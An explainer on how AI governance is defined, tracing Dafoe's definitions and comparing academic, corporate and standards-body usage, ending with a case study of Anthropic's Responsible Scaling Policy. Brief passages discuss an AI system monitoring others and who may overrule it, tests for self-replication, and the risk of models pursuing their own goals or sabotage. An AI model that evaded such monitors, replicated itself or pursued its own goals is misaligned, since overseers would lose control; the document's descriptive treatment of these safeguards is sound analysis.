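# What AI governance means: navigating the transition to advanced AI and deciding well about it

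## Where the definition comes from

AI governance means the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The term also refers to the research field that studies those arrangements and looks for better ones. Lawyers, political scientists, ethicists and engineers all work in the field, and they define it in different ways. One of the broadest definitions comes from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who wrote it while at the University of Oxford.

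Dafoe (2020) wrote in *AI Governance* that AI governance is about "how humanity can best navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI systems". He added that it is also about how people make decisions about AI, and which institutions and arrangements would help them decide well. He posted the essay on 17 September 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

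On its own, the part about the transition would cover nearly everything anyone does about AI, including chip design. The part about decisions narrows the subject and is largely factual, since social scientists can study how people decide to train a model, release it, buy it for a police force or ban it. The part about arrangements requires a value judgement, because judging which arrangements help requires a standard for a good decision, and the definition's two sentences don't provide one. Dafoe joins the two sentences with "It relates to", which leaves open whether improving decisions is all of navigating the transition or only part of it.

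Dafoe came to AI from the study of war and peace. According to his Oxford Martin School profile, *Allan Dafoe*, he was a professor at Yale before 2016 and researched peace between great powers and reputation and honour as motives for war. At Oxford he founded and directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He then moved to DeepMind, where he led a team on long-term strategy and governance, according to CSER's *Allan Dafoe*. GovAI's *Team* page now lists him as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at Google DeepMind, so he works for one of the companies whose decisions his definition covers.

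The Future of Humanity Institute was an Oxford research centre that studied humanity's long-term prospects until it closed in April 2024. GovAI took its name in 2018, when it was a group inside the institute with five full-time researchers by its own count. It is now an independent non-profit with a parent body in the United States and a subsidiary in England.

Political scientists use "governance" to mean more than government. *AI Governance*, Dafoe's 2022 handbook chapter, which shares its main title with the 2020 essay, includes behaviour, norms and institutions from every part of society. Governance in this sense includes a law against some use of face recognition, a journal's rules on publishing dangerous results, a company's internal review before it releases a model, and an unwritten habit among engineers. Political scientists also often use "institution" more broadly than people do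 in everyday speech, to mean any lasting social structure that shapes behaviour, including regulators, treaty bodies and unwritten norms.

### A definition of "AI strategy", 2017

Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, had used nearly the same sentence in September 2017 to define "AI strategy research". The wording in his careers guide, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, matches Dafoe's of 2020 exactly from "how humanity" to "advanced AI systems". Flynn then added "especially transformative AI" in brackets and listed political, economic, military, governance and ethical dimensions. He warned readers that his terms were tentative and not necessarily standard, and the post is now labelled "No longer endorsed".

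Flynn writes in an endnote that he adapted the definition lightly from Dafoe and from Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He does not name the document he took it from. The most likely source is Dafoe's research agenda, which appeared in August 2018 with a cover note dating the first draft to July 2017, two months before Flynn's post. Flynn quotes at length from "a draft document by Allan Dafoe" in another endnote, and mentions in the post that a broad research agenda is on its way. Dafoe therefore probably wrote the original sentence, alone or with Muehlhauser, though how much Muehlhauser contributed is unclear.

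In the draft that Flynn quotes, Dafoe still treated AI governance as only one of four clusters of research within AI *strategy*, alongside the technical landscape, AI politics and AI policy. Governance meant designing good rules and infrastructure, while policy meant crafting the measures to put that design into practice.

### The research agenda of 2018

Within a year, "governance", which had been the name of one cluster within the field, became part of the name of the whole field. Dafoe (2018) wrote in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* that the field of AI governance "studies how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced ...". The old governance cluster became "ideal governance", and the policy cluster dropped out.

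Parts of the text still reflect the old name. Dafoe kept the list of dimensions that Flynn had used, so governance is listed as one of the dimensions of AI governance. This is circular, though it made sense when the term being defined was strategy. The opening of the technical chapter still refers to a later study of "AI politics, ideal governance, and policy", although no chapter on policy follows.

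Besides the field, Dafoe defined an "AI governance problem" in two ways. The abstract defines it as the problem of devising global norms, policies and institutions that best ensure that people develop and use advanced AI beneficially. The introduction defines it as the problem of being ready for a particular scenario and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI. In that scenario, a year after the time of writing, a leading AI laboratory comes to believe that a big push would give it superhuman abilities in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months. These domains might include cyber-operations, persuasion, intelligence analysis or AI research itself. Nobody would know which abilities would come first, how hard it would be to build them safely, or which plan for using them would turn out well for the world.

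By 2020 Dafoe largely favored preparing for a crisis over designing a system of rules. He predicted that any attempt to draft a blueprint for international control of AI many years in advance would almost certainly fail. He still thought the attempt worth making, because people would gain competence and credibility that they could use when the time came. His example was nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, but the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on personalities, bargains and technical details that no early plan could have contained. This helps to explain why the 2020 definition refers to helping people decide well, while the 2018 abstract referred to devising institutions.

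In the agenda, Dafoe argues for putting institutions at the centre. He names four sources of catastrophe: totalitarian rule that AI makes hard to overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals do not fully match human values, and competition so intense that each party gives up what it values to keep pace. He treats all four as negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and notes that these harms would cross borders and generations. He concludes that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for addressing the risks.

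The argument supports the claim that good institutions are necessary better than the claim that they are sufficient. Markets and single states handle cross-border harms badly, so something has to make the parties take account of those harms. But good institutions would be enough only if engineers could learn to build safe systems in whatever time those institutions gave them, and the argument about externalities doesn't show that they could. The claim also depends on a broad reading of "institutions", which Dafoe says includes norms and political arrangements. Elsewhere in the same document he uses the word more narrowly, writing that international cooperation often begins with norms, proceeds to treaties and "consolidates with institutions" such as the World Trade Organization. The later phrase "institutions and arrangements" avoids this problem.

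### The three clusters

Dafoe explains how the research divides by comparing it to planning a new city. Work on the *technical landscape* corresponds to studying the price and strength of steel. It involves mapping which AI capabilities could arrive and in what order, modelling how progress depends on computing power, talent, data and time, and estimating the cost of making systems safe. Some of these questions bear directly on diplomacy. For instance, if outsiders cannot observe whether a system is safe, states will struggle to verify a safety agreement without intrusive inspections.

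*AI politics* corresponds to the competing motives of the city's developers, residents and businesses. Dafoe includes domestic politics in this cluster, such as whether surveillance and automated persuasion would make authoritarian governments more durable. He also includes the international economy, and asks whether states will come to see AI as an industry too important to leave to free trade. He suggests that international security may be the most important topic of all. Its questions include what could start a race between countries, how much it matters who leads, and when a government would take control of AI research or close it to outsiders.

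The third cluster, *ideal governance*, corresponds to the master plan. Researchers ask what values a global system for governing AI should pursue, which mechanisms would serve those values and reassure powerful parties, and what vision of the benefits could persuade rivals to cooperate. Dafoe calls this the least developed of the three clusters, both in his document and in the research community. The analogy is also weakest here, because a city usually has an authority that can adopt a master plan, and no body can do so for AI worldwide.

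Dafoe explains in a preface that he concentrates on extreme risks because he is writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes, including many effective altruists. He adds that this focus need not imply that such risks are probable or that they matter most. The sentence about navigating the transition doesn't mention extreme risk, so someone who reads it alone could easily miss that the original document emphasized it.

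The agenda also defines "transformative AI", the term in Flynn's definition. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had described it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dafoe used the term more broadly, for AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power", and called changes on Karnofsky's scale "revolutionary". He granted that the broader definition might draw attention away from the largest effects, but argued that great changes can start from small achievements, and that the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. The 2022 chapter gives both definitions, though Karnofsky's stricter one is more common.

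### Decisions enter the definition, 2019 to 2022

The agenda's one-sentence definition of the field does not include decisions, but they are prominent in the slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019), which offer two definitions of governance. The descriptive one is the processes by which people make and implement decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. The normative one is a good set of such processes, where good usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. The slides also restore the policy cluster, which was absent in 2018, as the "translation of long-term goals into concrete near-term policy actions".

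The 2020 definition combines the two strands. Dafoe credits it to the 2018 agenda in a footnote. That is right for the sentence about the transition, though the words "a world with" match Flynn's version more closely than the agenda's. The sentence about decisions is closer to the slides.

Two footnotes define the main terms. AI means "machines capable of sophisticated information processing", a description so broad that its scope depends almost entirely on how one reads "sophisticated". Dafoe uses "advanced AI" to gesture towards systems substantially more capable and dangerous than those of 2020. Such systems need not be general, so the term is not a synonym for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. Dafoe had used the same footnote in 2018, with 2018 as the year of comparison. Keeping the year fixed at 2020 is more useful than continually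 updating it, because no existing system could ever count as advanced if the comparison were always with the present.

Dafoe wrote the essay mainly for longtermists, who believe that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, but he insisted that people concerned with present-day policy also had reason to value the field. Longtermists worry especially about existential risks, which Dafoe, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines as risks of human extinction or of some other destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The second kind matters for governance because it includes a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove, even if everyone survived it. Dafoe also wanted his readers to think beyond a single superintelligent machine and see AI as many interacting systems and as a general purpose technology like electricity.

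Dafoe gave the most careful version in his 2022 chapter, the first in Bullock, Chen and colleagues' *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (print edition dated 2024). He uses "AI governance" descriptively for the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI. He also uses it normatively for the aspiration that these promote good decisions, by which he means effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive ones.

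"Safe" is new since the 2019 slides. The adjectives now describe decisions instead of processes, which suits "safe" and "effective" better than "inclusive", since "inclusive" more naturally describes who took part. The larger improvement over the 2020 wording is that the chapter distinguishes governance as it exists from good governance. A state that uses law and surveillance to steer AI towards repression is governing AI in the descriptive sense, and a critic can accept this while believing that it governs badly. The 2020 definition uses "best" in one sentence and "well" in the other, so it has no plain word for that kind of governance.

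Dafoe kept the older sentence in the chapter, just after the new definition, introducing it as "one formulation" of what the field studies. It reappears in a July 2024 biography in his *Select Recorded Talks*, which describes his personal mission as helping humanity "safely navigate the transition to advanced AI".

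## What counts as AI governance

In his 2022 chapter, Dafoe distinguished governance as it exists from good governance, but the term "AI governance" can also refer to either a practice or the field that studies it. He includes both in the chapter's abstract, where AI governance means the norms and institutions that shape AI "as well as the policy and research efforts to make it go well". Someone who writes that AI governance needs more people could therefore be asking for inspectors of AI systems or for doctoral students.

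The ambiguity causes trouble even for careful writers. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) ask how AI companies can cooperate on safety without breaking European Union (EU) competition law. A footnote defines AI governance as the study or practice of the systems, including laws, that govern AI or should govern it. Competition law binds AI developers and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, so it is part of AI governance under this definition. In the main text, however, they use the term for a research community with its own concerns and aims, which competition law might obstruct. Each use makes sense separately, but a reader who applies the footnote's definition to the main text will conclude that one part of AI governance obstructs another, which may be true but is not the article's point.

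Confusing what governance is with what it should be probably does more damage, because organisations have a reason to encourage it. A company that claims to "have AI governance" may mean only that it has a committee and a written procedure. Listeners who take governance to mean good governance will conclude that the company manages its AI safely, even if the committee has never stopped anything. That usage also makes "bad AI governance" a contradiction, so critics of a weak or oppressive regime have to argue that it is not governance at all, and they end up debating the definition.

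The opposite mistake is to count everything that shapes AI as governance. Competition between developers shapes AI, and so would a military coup in a country that makes advanced chips, if the new rulers seized the factories. Dafoe evidently means something narrower, since he writes of "ungoverned" military and economic competition and lists military coups among the failures of political control. But his descriptive definition isn't that narrow. It covers any institution that shapes how people build and deploy AI, which includes markets if "institution" has the broad sense political scientists give it. A coup fits less well because it is an event, though the decrees that followed it would count.

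### Definitions from the research field

Hua and Belfield define AI governance in a footnote adopted from earlier work. The footnote expresses both ambiguities with the word "or" and describes governance as the "study or practice" of systems that "govern or should govern" AI. These systems include norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions, both local and global. They apply to AI from research through to everyday use, and anyone might do the governing. The definition adds "processes" and "use" to Dafoe's list, which makes it clearer that AI governance includes a school's rule on chatbots or a hospital's sign-off procedure.

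The footnote gives no purpose beyond what "should" implies, so people with opposite views of what AI is for can all accept it. But nobody can apply the "should" half without a standard from elsewhere. The wording is also circular, since it explains governance in terms of governance systems that govern.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), by Matthijs Maas, is the fullest collection of such definitions. It has 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI alone. Maas sorts governance terms into tools for intervening in AI development and names for the field of practice, and lists "AI governance" under both. Some of the definitions differ a good deal. One defines governance as setting up incentives so that people act towards a desired outcome, which assumes that somebody has chosen the outcome. Another includes politics alongside norms and laws, so it comes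 closest to counting a coup as governance.

Maas then offers a synthesis, suggesting that the field is the "study and shaping" of governance systems that affect existing and future AI, in ways that help the world choose what role advanced AI will have and navigate the transition. His list of systems is the same as Hua and Belfield's, but he replaces "practice" with "shaping". A bank clerk who fills in an approval form practises governance without shaping it, so Maas's wording excludes the clerk, whom Hua and Belfield's includes.

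Maas also states a goal, and it goes further than Dafoe's. Navigating a transition means accepting that it is coming, whereas a world that chooses the role of advanced AI might choose a small one. Saying that "the world" chooses leaves open how billions of people would do so. The phrase "in ways that help" could also apply to either the researchers' work or the governance systems they study. On the first reading, the field is open to anyone with the right aim. On the second, researchers would have to leave out harmful systems, which are surely among those most in need of study.

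### The organisational sense

In business research the term has a much narrower meaning. Schneider, Abraham and colleagues (2022) define it in *Artificial Intelligence Governance For Businesses* as the rules, practices and processes that ensure a company's AI "sustains and extends the organization's strategies and objectives". They wrote the paper because they found little on the subject. Their search of article abstracts gave 1,627 hits, many of them duplicates, and they kept 30 articles. Even those did not cover practical questions such as how to put a value on data.

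Their framework focuses on the individual firm and its projects. Executives, perhaps with an interdisciplinary council, govern data, machine-learning models and complete AI systems. They do this by assigning roles and authority, setting procedures for decisions and monitoring, and getting departments to work together.

Schneider and colleagues define governance as serving the company's own goals, such as profitability and efficiency. They class legal requirements as "antecedents", conditions outside a company's governance that it can influence only marginally. They warn that biased AI decisions endanger a company's reputation and could have legal consequences. But a lender that profited from unfair loans could satisfy their definition if the loans were legal and caused no scandal.

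Standards bodies also start from the organisation. ISO/IEC 38507, an international standard published in 2022, guides an organisation's governing body, usually a board, in overseeing the use of AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which the organisation handles AI. On this view, the board directs and monitors the use of AI, and managers carry out its decisions.

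The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made Govern one of the four functions in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, alongside Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers the policies, responsibilities and culture that the rest of the framework depends on. NIST asks organisations to consider harm to people and ecosystems as well as their own success, but the organisations still do the governing.

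AI governance in this sense is also a profession. The IAPP, an association that developed around privacy work, now serves people who work on AI governance inside organisations. IAPP's *AI Governance in Practice Report 2024* (2024) describes a governance programme that lets a business pursue competitive opportunities while minimising financial, operational and reputational risks to itself. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) presents investment in sound AI frameworks as a way for global companies to "move faster and scale better".

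Dafoe, by contrast, worries that a race for advanced AI will push developers to cut corners on safety. A person could therefore do AI governance in the professional sense while speeding up the race that governance in Dafoe's sense should restrain.

Writers easily slip from one sense to the other. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) defines governance as the policies, practices and processes that organisations use to manage AI responsibly, and distinguishes it from the formal rules that governments make. The next paragraph calls for consensus among states on AI governance, and the paper then discusses United Nations proposals for worldwide institutions. The meaning must have changed, because states hardly need to agree on every company's internal risk procedures. The word "responsibly" also makes governance good by definition, so an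 organisation that follows reckless procedures of its own would have no AI governance at all.

### Attempts to join the levels

IAPP's *Key terms for AI governance* (2023), a glossary that the association has revised several times, defines AI governance as a system of laws, policies, frameworks, practices and processes at international, national and organisational levels. The system helps "various stakeholders" oversee AI so that it matches their objectives, is developed and used responsibly and ethically, and complies with applicable requirements.

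Those ends can conflict. A bank wants few defaults, an applicant wants a loan, and a supervisor may want a reason for every refusal. All three are stakeholders, and the definition has no rule for whose objectives come first.

Francisco Herrera, a computer scientist at the University of Granada who co-wrote the 2025 paper, has since proposed a far wider definition. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), he calls AI governance "regime alignment", which differs from aligning an AI system with its principals' goals. He describes AI as a loop in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes capability possible, capability may or may not raise productivity, and the expectation of productivity attracts more finance. These parts can fall out of alignment, for instance when investors pay for data centres expecting returns that arrive late or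 never.

For Herrera, governance means noticing and correcting such mismatches before they become entrenched. Many kinds of institution take part, and their tools include competition policy, public investment and procurement as well as law and audits. The goal is a sustainable balance, which he would judge by welfare, fair distribution, resilience and legitimacy. Oddly, he includes "governance capacity" among the things governance must balance, so institutions must also manage their own ability to govern. He presents the scheme as a conceptual synthesis and has not tested it against data.

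### Five hard cases

Five hypothetical cases show how the definitions differ. A bank requires staff to complete a checklist before deploying a credit model. A government restricts exports of advanced chips. Researchers share a norm against publishing the details of a dangerous method. Two developers fight a price war. A company uses one AI system to monitor others and block some of their actions. No source classifies all five, so the verdicts here are inferences from each definition's wording.

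| Definition | Credit checklist | Chip export rule | Publication norm | Price war | AI that supervises AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe, descriptive sense | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, though the market might count | Yes, together with the rules for its use |
| Dafoe, normative sense | If it promotes good decisions | If it promotes good decisions | If it promotes good decisions | No | If it promotes good decisions |
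| Hua and Belfield | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as part of a process |
| Institute for Law & AI | Mainly as an object of study | Yes, if it helps the world choose AI's role | Yes, if it helps the world choose AI's role | No | Yes, if it helps the world choose AI's role |
| Schneider and colleagues | Yes | No, an outside condition | Only if a company adopts it | No | Yes, and the monitor needs governing too |
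| ISO/IEC 38507 and 42001; NIST's Govern | Yes | No | Only if an organisation adopts it | No | Yes, as a control |
| Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues | Yes, if responsible | No, it is regulation | Only if an organisation adopts it | No | Yes, if responsible |
| *Key terms for AI governance* | Yes | Yes | Probably, as a practice | No | Yes, as a practice |
| Herrera | Yes, but insufficient alone | Yes | Probably | No, but competition policy could address it | Yes, as a form of auditing |

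The definitions differ most clearly on the export rule. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats such controls as one way governments already govern AI, even though the rule concerns hardware. Chips are physical objects and only a few companies make the advanced ones, so a government can count them and keep them from a buyer, which is much harder with data or algorithms. For a chipmaker, the same rule is an outside constraint, and governance in the organisational sense is the procedure its staff use to check customers.

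Sastry and colleagues introduce AI governance as the norms, institutions and policies that can influence AI "for the better". In practice, they accept that a measure can be both governance and a mistake, since they warn that details of its design could make a control on computing power do more harm than good. They use "policymaker" for any authority that can change norms, laws or behaviour, including decision-makers at AI companies and standards bodies. They call such authorities "ideally legitimate", which implies that an illegitimate one could still govern.

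Definitions centred on organisations leave out the publication norm unless a laboratory writes it into its own review procedure. That seems a defect, because an informal norm is most useful where no organisation has authority over everyone who could publish. Turning the norm into a formal agreement between rival companies raises a legal difficulty. Hua and Belfield include agreements and information exchanges between competitors among the forms of cooperation that companies need to check against EU competition law.

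No definition clearly covers the price war, though the wording doesn't always make clear why. A price war can shape AI a great deal, by giving more people access to systems and by reducing the money available for safety. But the developers cut prices to win customers, not to direct how others build or use AI. Competition law forbids them to end the price war by agreeing on prices, and that prohibition is governance on any definition that includes law. Economists who follow Oliver Williamson would add that a market is itself a governance structure, an alternative to organising the same work inside a firm, but they needn't call every price cut an act of governing.

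The supervising AI system is hard to classify because these definitions mostly assume that people and their organisations do the governing. Hua and Belfield define an AI system as software that runs "under the direction of humans operating in some institutional context", so by their definition people govern and the monitor is their tool. That description fits a monitor whose thresholds a safety team sets and whose decisions the team can reverse, but it fits poorly if the monitor revises its own thresholds and nobody checks.

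Dafoe compares controlling AI to the old problem of controlling armies, corporations and political parties. He expects the two problems to intertwine as AI grows more capable and makes some groups more powerful. On that view, who in the company may overrule the monitor or switch it off matters as much as how well the monitor works.

### The objection from breadth

A critic can extend the point about markets to other lasting structures that shape how people build AI. Immigration law affects where engineers may work, school curricula affect how many engineers there are, and electricity tariffs affect where companies build data centres. If all of these count as AI governance, the term conveys very little, and a field that studies them all has no obvious way to decide what its members should know.

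Dafoe argues that the field should have a scope "commensurate to the challenges". He classes AI as a general purpose technology, one that feeds into many processes and prompts further inventions in each, so its effects are broad and hard to foresee. Lessons from one area often carry over to another, and the knowledge needed to solve a problem may come from a discipline that nobody thought to consult. He also recommends what he calls scalable governance, which is work on pressing problems that will still be useful for extreme ones later. The Institute for Law & AI review quotes this passage to support its own inclusive definition.

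This is a good defence of a broad research field, but a weaker defence of a broad definition of the practice. Researchers may need to study things that the term doesn't cover. Epidemiologists study housing because disease spreads in crowded rooms, but that doesn't make renting out rooms a form of medicine. Likewise, a governance researcher can study electricity tariffs without calling them AI governance.

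Much of the objection would be met if an arrangement counted as AI governance only when people maintain it at least partly to direct how AI is built or used. This would include the checklist, the export rule and the publication norm, but exclude the price war and the ordinary electricity tariff. It would still cover bad governance, since people can direct AI towards bad ends.

The restriction creates a problem with general laws. Legislators wrote much of contract, discrimination and competition law before AI mattered commercially, yet those laws can tightly constrain developers. One could say that they become AI governance when an authority applies them to AI. That seems sensible, though the same statute would then count in some cases and not in others.

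How precise a definition of AI governance should be depends on who needs it. The Institute for Law & AI review sorts definitions of AI by whether they are meant for building, studying or regulating the technology, and definitions of governance can be sorted the same way. In law, a badly drawn boundary does direct harm. US export controls in the 1990s began with a threshold for "high-performance computers" of 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to revise it six times within a decade as ordinary machines exceeded it.

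The definition of AI governance matters more to funders and employers than to researchers, because a foundation that pays for "AI governance" and a bank that recruits for it may want entirely different work. Researchers have much less to lose if they disagree about whether an article on electricity tariffs belongs to their field.

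## How governance differs from policy, regulation and strategy

Policy, regulation, law and soft law are all part of AI governance in the broad sense, while AI strategy is a field of study that informs it. Writers often use these terms interchangeably, and some use a term for the whole subject that others use for only part of it.

An *AI policy* is a measure that a particular body, usually a government, adopts about AI. Some AI policies, such as government funding for AI safety research, do not restrict anyone and so are not regulation. Governance is wider than policy because it also includes the institutions that adopt such measures, as well as habits and norms that nobody formally adopted.

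*Regulation* means the rules a public authority imposes on conduct, and the checks and penalties that enforce them. For example, once the EU AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027, a company will have to put software for sorting job applications through a conformity assessment before selling it. Regulation is one way governments carry out policy.

*Law* covers every rule that courts treat as binding, including many that no regulator administers. If a driverless car injures a pedestrian, the pedestrian can usually sue, and manufacturers design their cars with such lawsuits in mind. Law can therefore help govern AI even where nobody has written a statute about it.

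Lawyers use the term *soft law* for written standards that guide conduct without legally binding anyone. The AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, are soft law. The commitments that AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 were also voluntary. Governments often choose soft law because they can agree on it sooner than on a statute. Some lawyers reserve the term for documents issued by states or international bodies, while others include companies' own codes.

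*AI strategy* is the study of large questions about which outcomes and priorities to pursue as AI advances. For example, Miles Brundage asks in his 2017 careers guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, whether people should want a few actors to have AI, or many. An answer would affect which rules make sense, though it would not itself be a rule. A government that wanted many people to have powerful AI might subsidise access to computing power, while one that feared widespread access might restrict who can download a model.

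People in the field have disagreed about whether policy should wait for strategy. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Carrick Flynn argued that most policy work should wait, because nobody yet knew, for instance, whether tighter or looser intellectual property law for machine learning would help. Legislators rarely reverse a law they have just passed, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop. He thought only three or four recommendations to governments were safe to make, including funding safety research and avoiding arms races. A commenter replied that other people would not wait, and those who cared less about rigour and welfare would gain influence in the meantime. The commenter seems to have been right that others would not wait, since companies and legislators have now written many rules without settling the questions Flynn listed.

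### Where usage conflicts

Brundage defined AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI". He chose "societal" over "governmental" because many people outside government make decisions that amount to policy. His definition has almost the same scope as Dafoe's later sentence about how people make decisions about AI, so much of what people now call AI governance was called "policy and strategy" in 2017.

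Brundage also treated strategy as a part of policy, mostly under the heading of "long-term AI policy". In the draft that Flynn quoted the same year, Dafoe instead made policy one of four parts of strategy. Both men worked on AI at Oxford, so even close colleagues used the terms differently.

Company rules are hard to classify for a different reason. One definition of AI policy in the Institute for Law & AI review is "concrete soft or hard governance measures", ranging from codes of conduct to legislation, so a company's code counts as policy under it. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, lists Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as "enacted by a private-sector company" and gives dates for its proposal and enactment, as though it were a bill. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues list the "regulatory context" and "AI governance" separately, as two of four connected dimensions of responsible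 AI.

"Regulation" and "strategy" have official meanings too. In EU law, a Regulation is a statute that applies directly in every member state, and the AI Act is one. In the United States, regulations are usually the detailed rules that agencies write under a statute. A government's "national AI strategy" is normally a plan of action, so it is policy in the sense used here.

### From a company's promise to a statute

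In September 2023 Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to test its models for dangerous abilities and to hold back any model it could not yet handle safely. That promise has since belonged, at different times, to nearly every category above.

Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Level 3 applied to a model that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that passed half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could replicate itself. Anthropic would run its tests every three months and whenever "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to leave a margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute between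 a test's warning and the point at which a model became dangerous. If a test gave warning and the next level's security measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause training.

No law required Anthropic to adopt its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the RSP as something the company was "unilaterally adopting", though the British government was by then urging developers to adopt such rules. If Anthropic ignored the RSP's safeguards, it would break only a promise, but a distributor that ignored them could break a contract, because Anthropic undertook to write the same or similar safeguards into its contracts with distributors.

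| Step | Who decided | Whom it binds | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first RSP, September 2023 | Anthropic, whose board must approve changes | Anthropic, by its own promise | A report to the board, and damage to the company's reputation |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea | The companies that signed | No legal penalty |
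| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Independent experts drafted it and the European Commission endorsed it | Companies that sign; the AI Act binds the others as well | No fine under the code itself, but up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | The state legislature and governor | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties falling on those with revenue above $500 million | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
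| Anthropic's rewrite, February 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, by its own promise | As in 2023 |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The state legislature and governor | Large developers of frontier models | A civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

At Seoul, Anthropic's competitors made the promise too. The companies committed to publish safety frameworks, to define which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. By early 2026, twelve companies, including Anthropic, had adopted such frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI.

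The EU code is soft law attached to a statute, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The code describes one way of doing so. A company may decline to sign it, as Meta did, but must then show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

California's SB 53 legally requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them choose most of what goes into it. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. In effect, the state enforces rules that the company wrote and can rewrite. Legislators did set their own definition of catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That is a lower bar than in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which described catastrophes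 as causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, which relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois legislators considered frontier model safety in SB 315.

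Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The Commission proposed the EU Act in 2021, two years before the first RSP, so in the EU the frameworks could have been a foundation only for the code and for the provisions on general-purpose models added to the Act later.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic had relaxed its own rules before. In October 2024, when it replaced the first RSP, it published a list of its shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the first RSP required, and the new policy dropped that requirement. Anthropic judged that these lapses had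 not made its models meaningfully less safe. They look small, but Anthropic itself assessed their effect and then loosened the rules it had broken.

The change of 24 February 2026 was much larger. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when Anthropic has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched their safeguards. Anthropic makes no promise to wait if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, although the temptation to release early would be greatest then.

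Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If careful companies paused and careless ones did not, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In 2023, the same worry had led Anthropic to nearly the opposite conclusion. To avoid a "race to the bottom", a footnote to the first RSP excluded other companies' language models from the baseline for measuring risk. It added that a danger from other models would not make the same danger acceptable in Anthropic's.

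Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Williams and Freund point out that the promise always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Yet in that version Anthropic also called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards, and most readers would take this to mean that it would stop. Before the rewrite, Anthropic began with strict safeguards that it might relax if others lagged, whereas it now begins with weaker ones that it will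 strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead.

The timing also gives reason for suspicion. On 10 February Anthropic reported that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed this threshold, the old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue its own goals. Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy, replacing the threshold with a more demanding one and dropping the requirement. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, so the change did not simply hide the problem. Williams and Freund relay the company's argument that burdensome thresholds had given it a reason not to admit reaching them.

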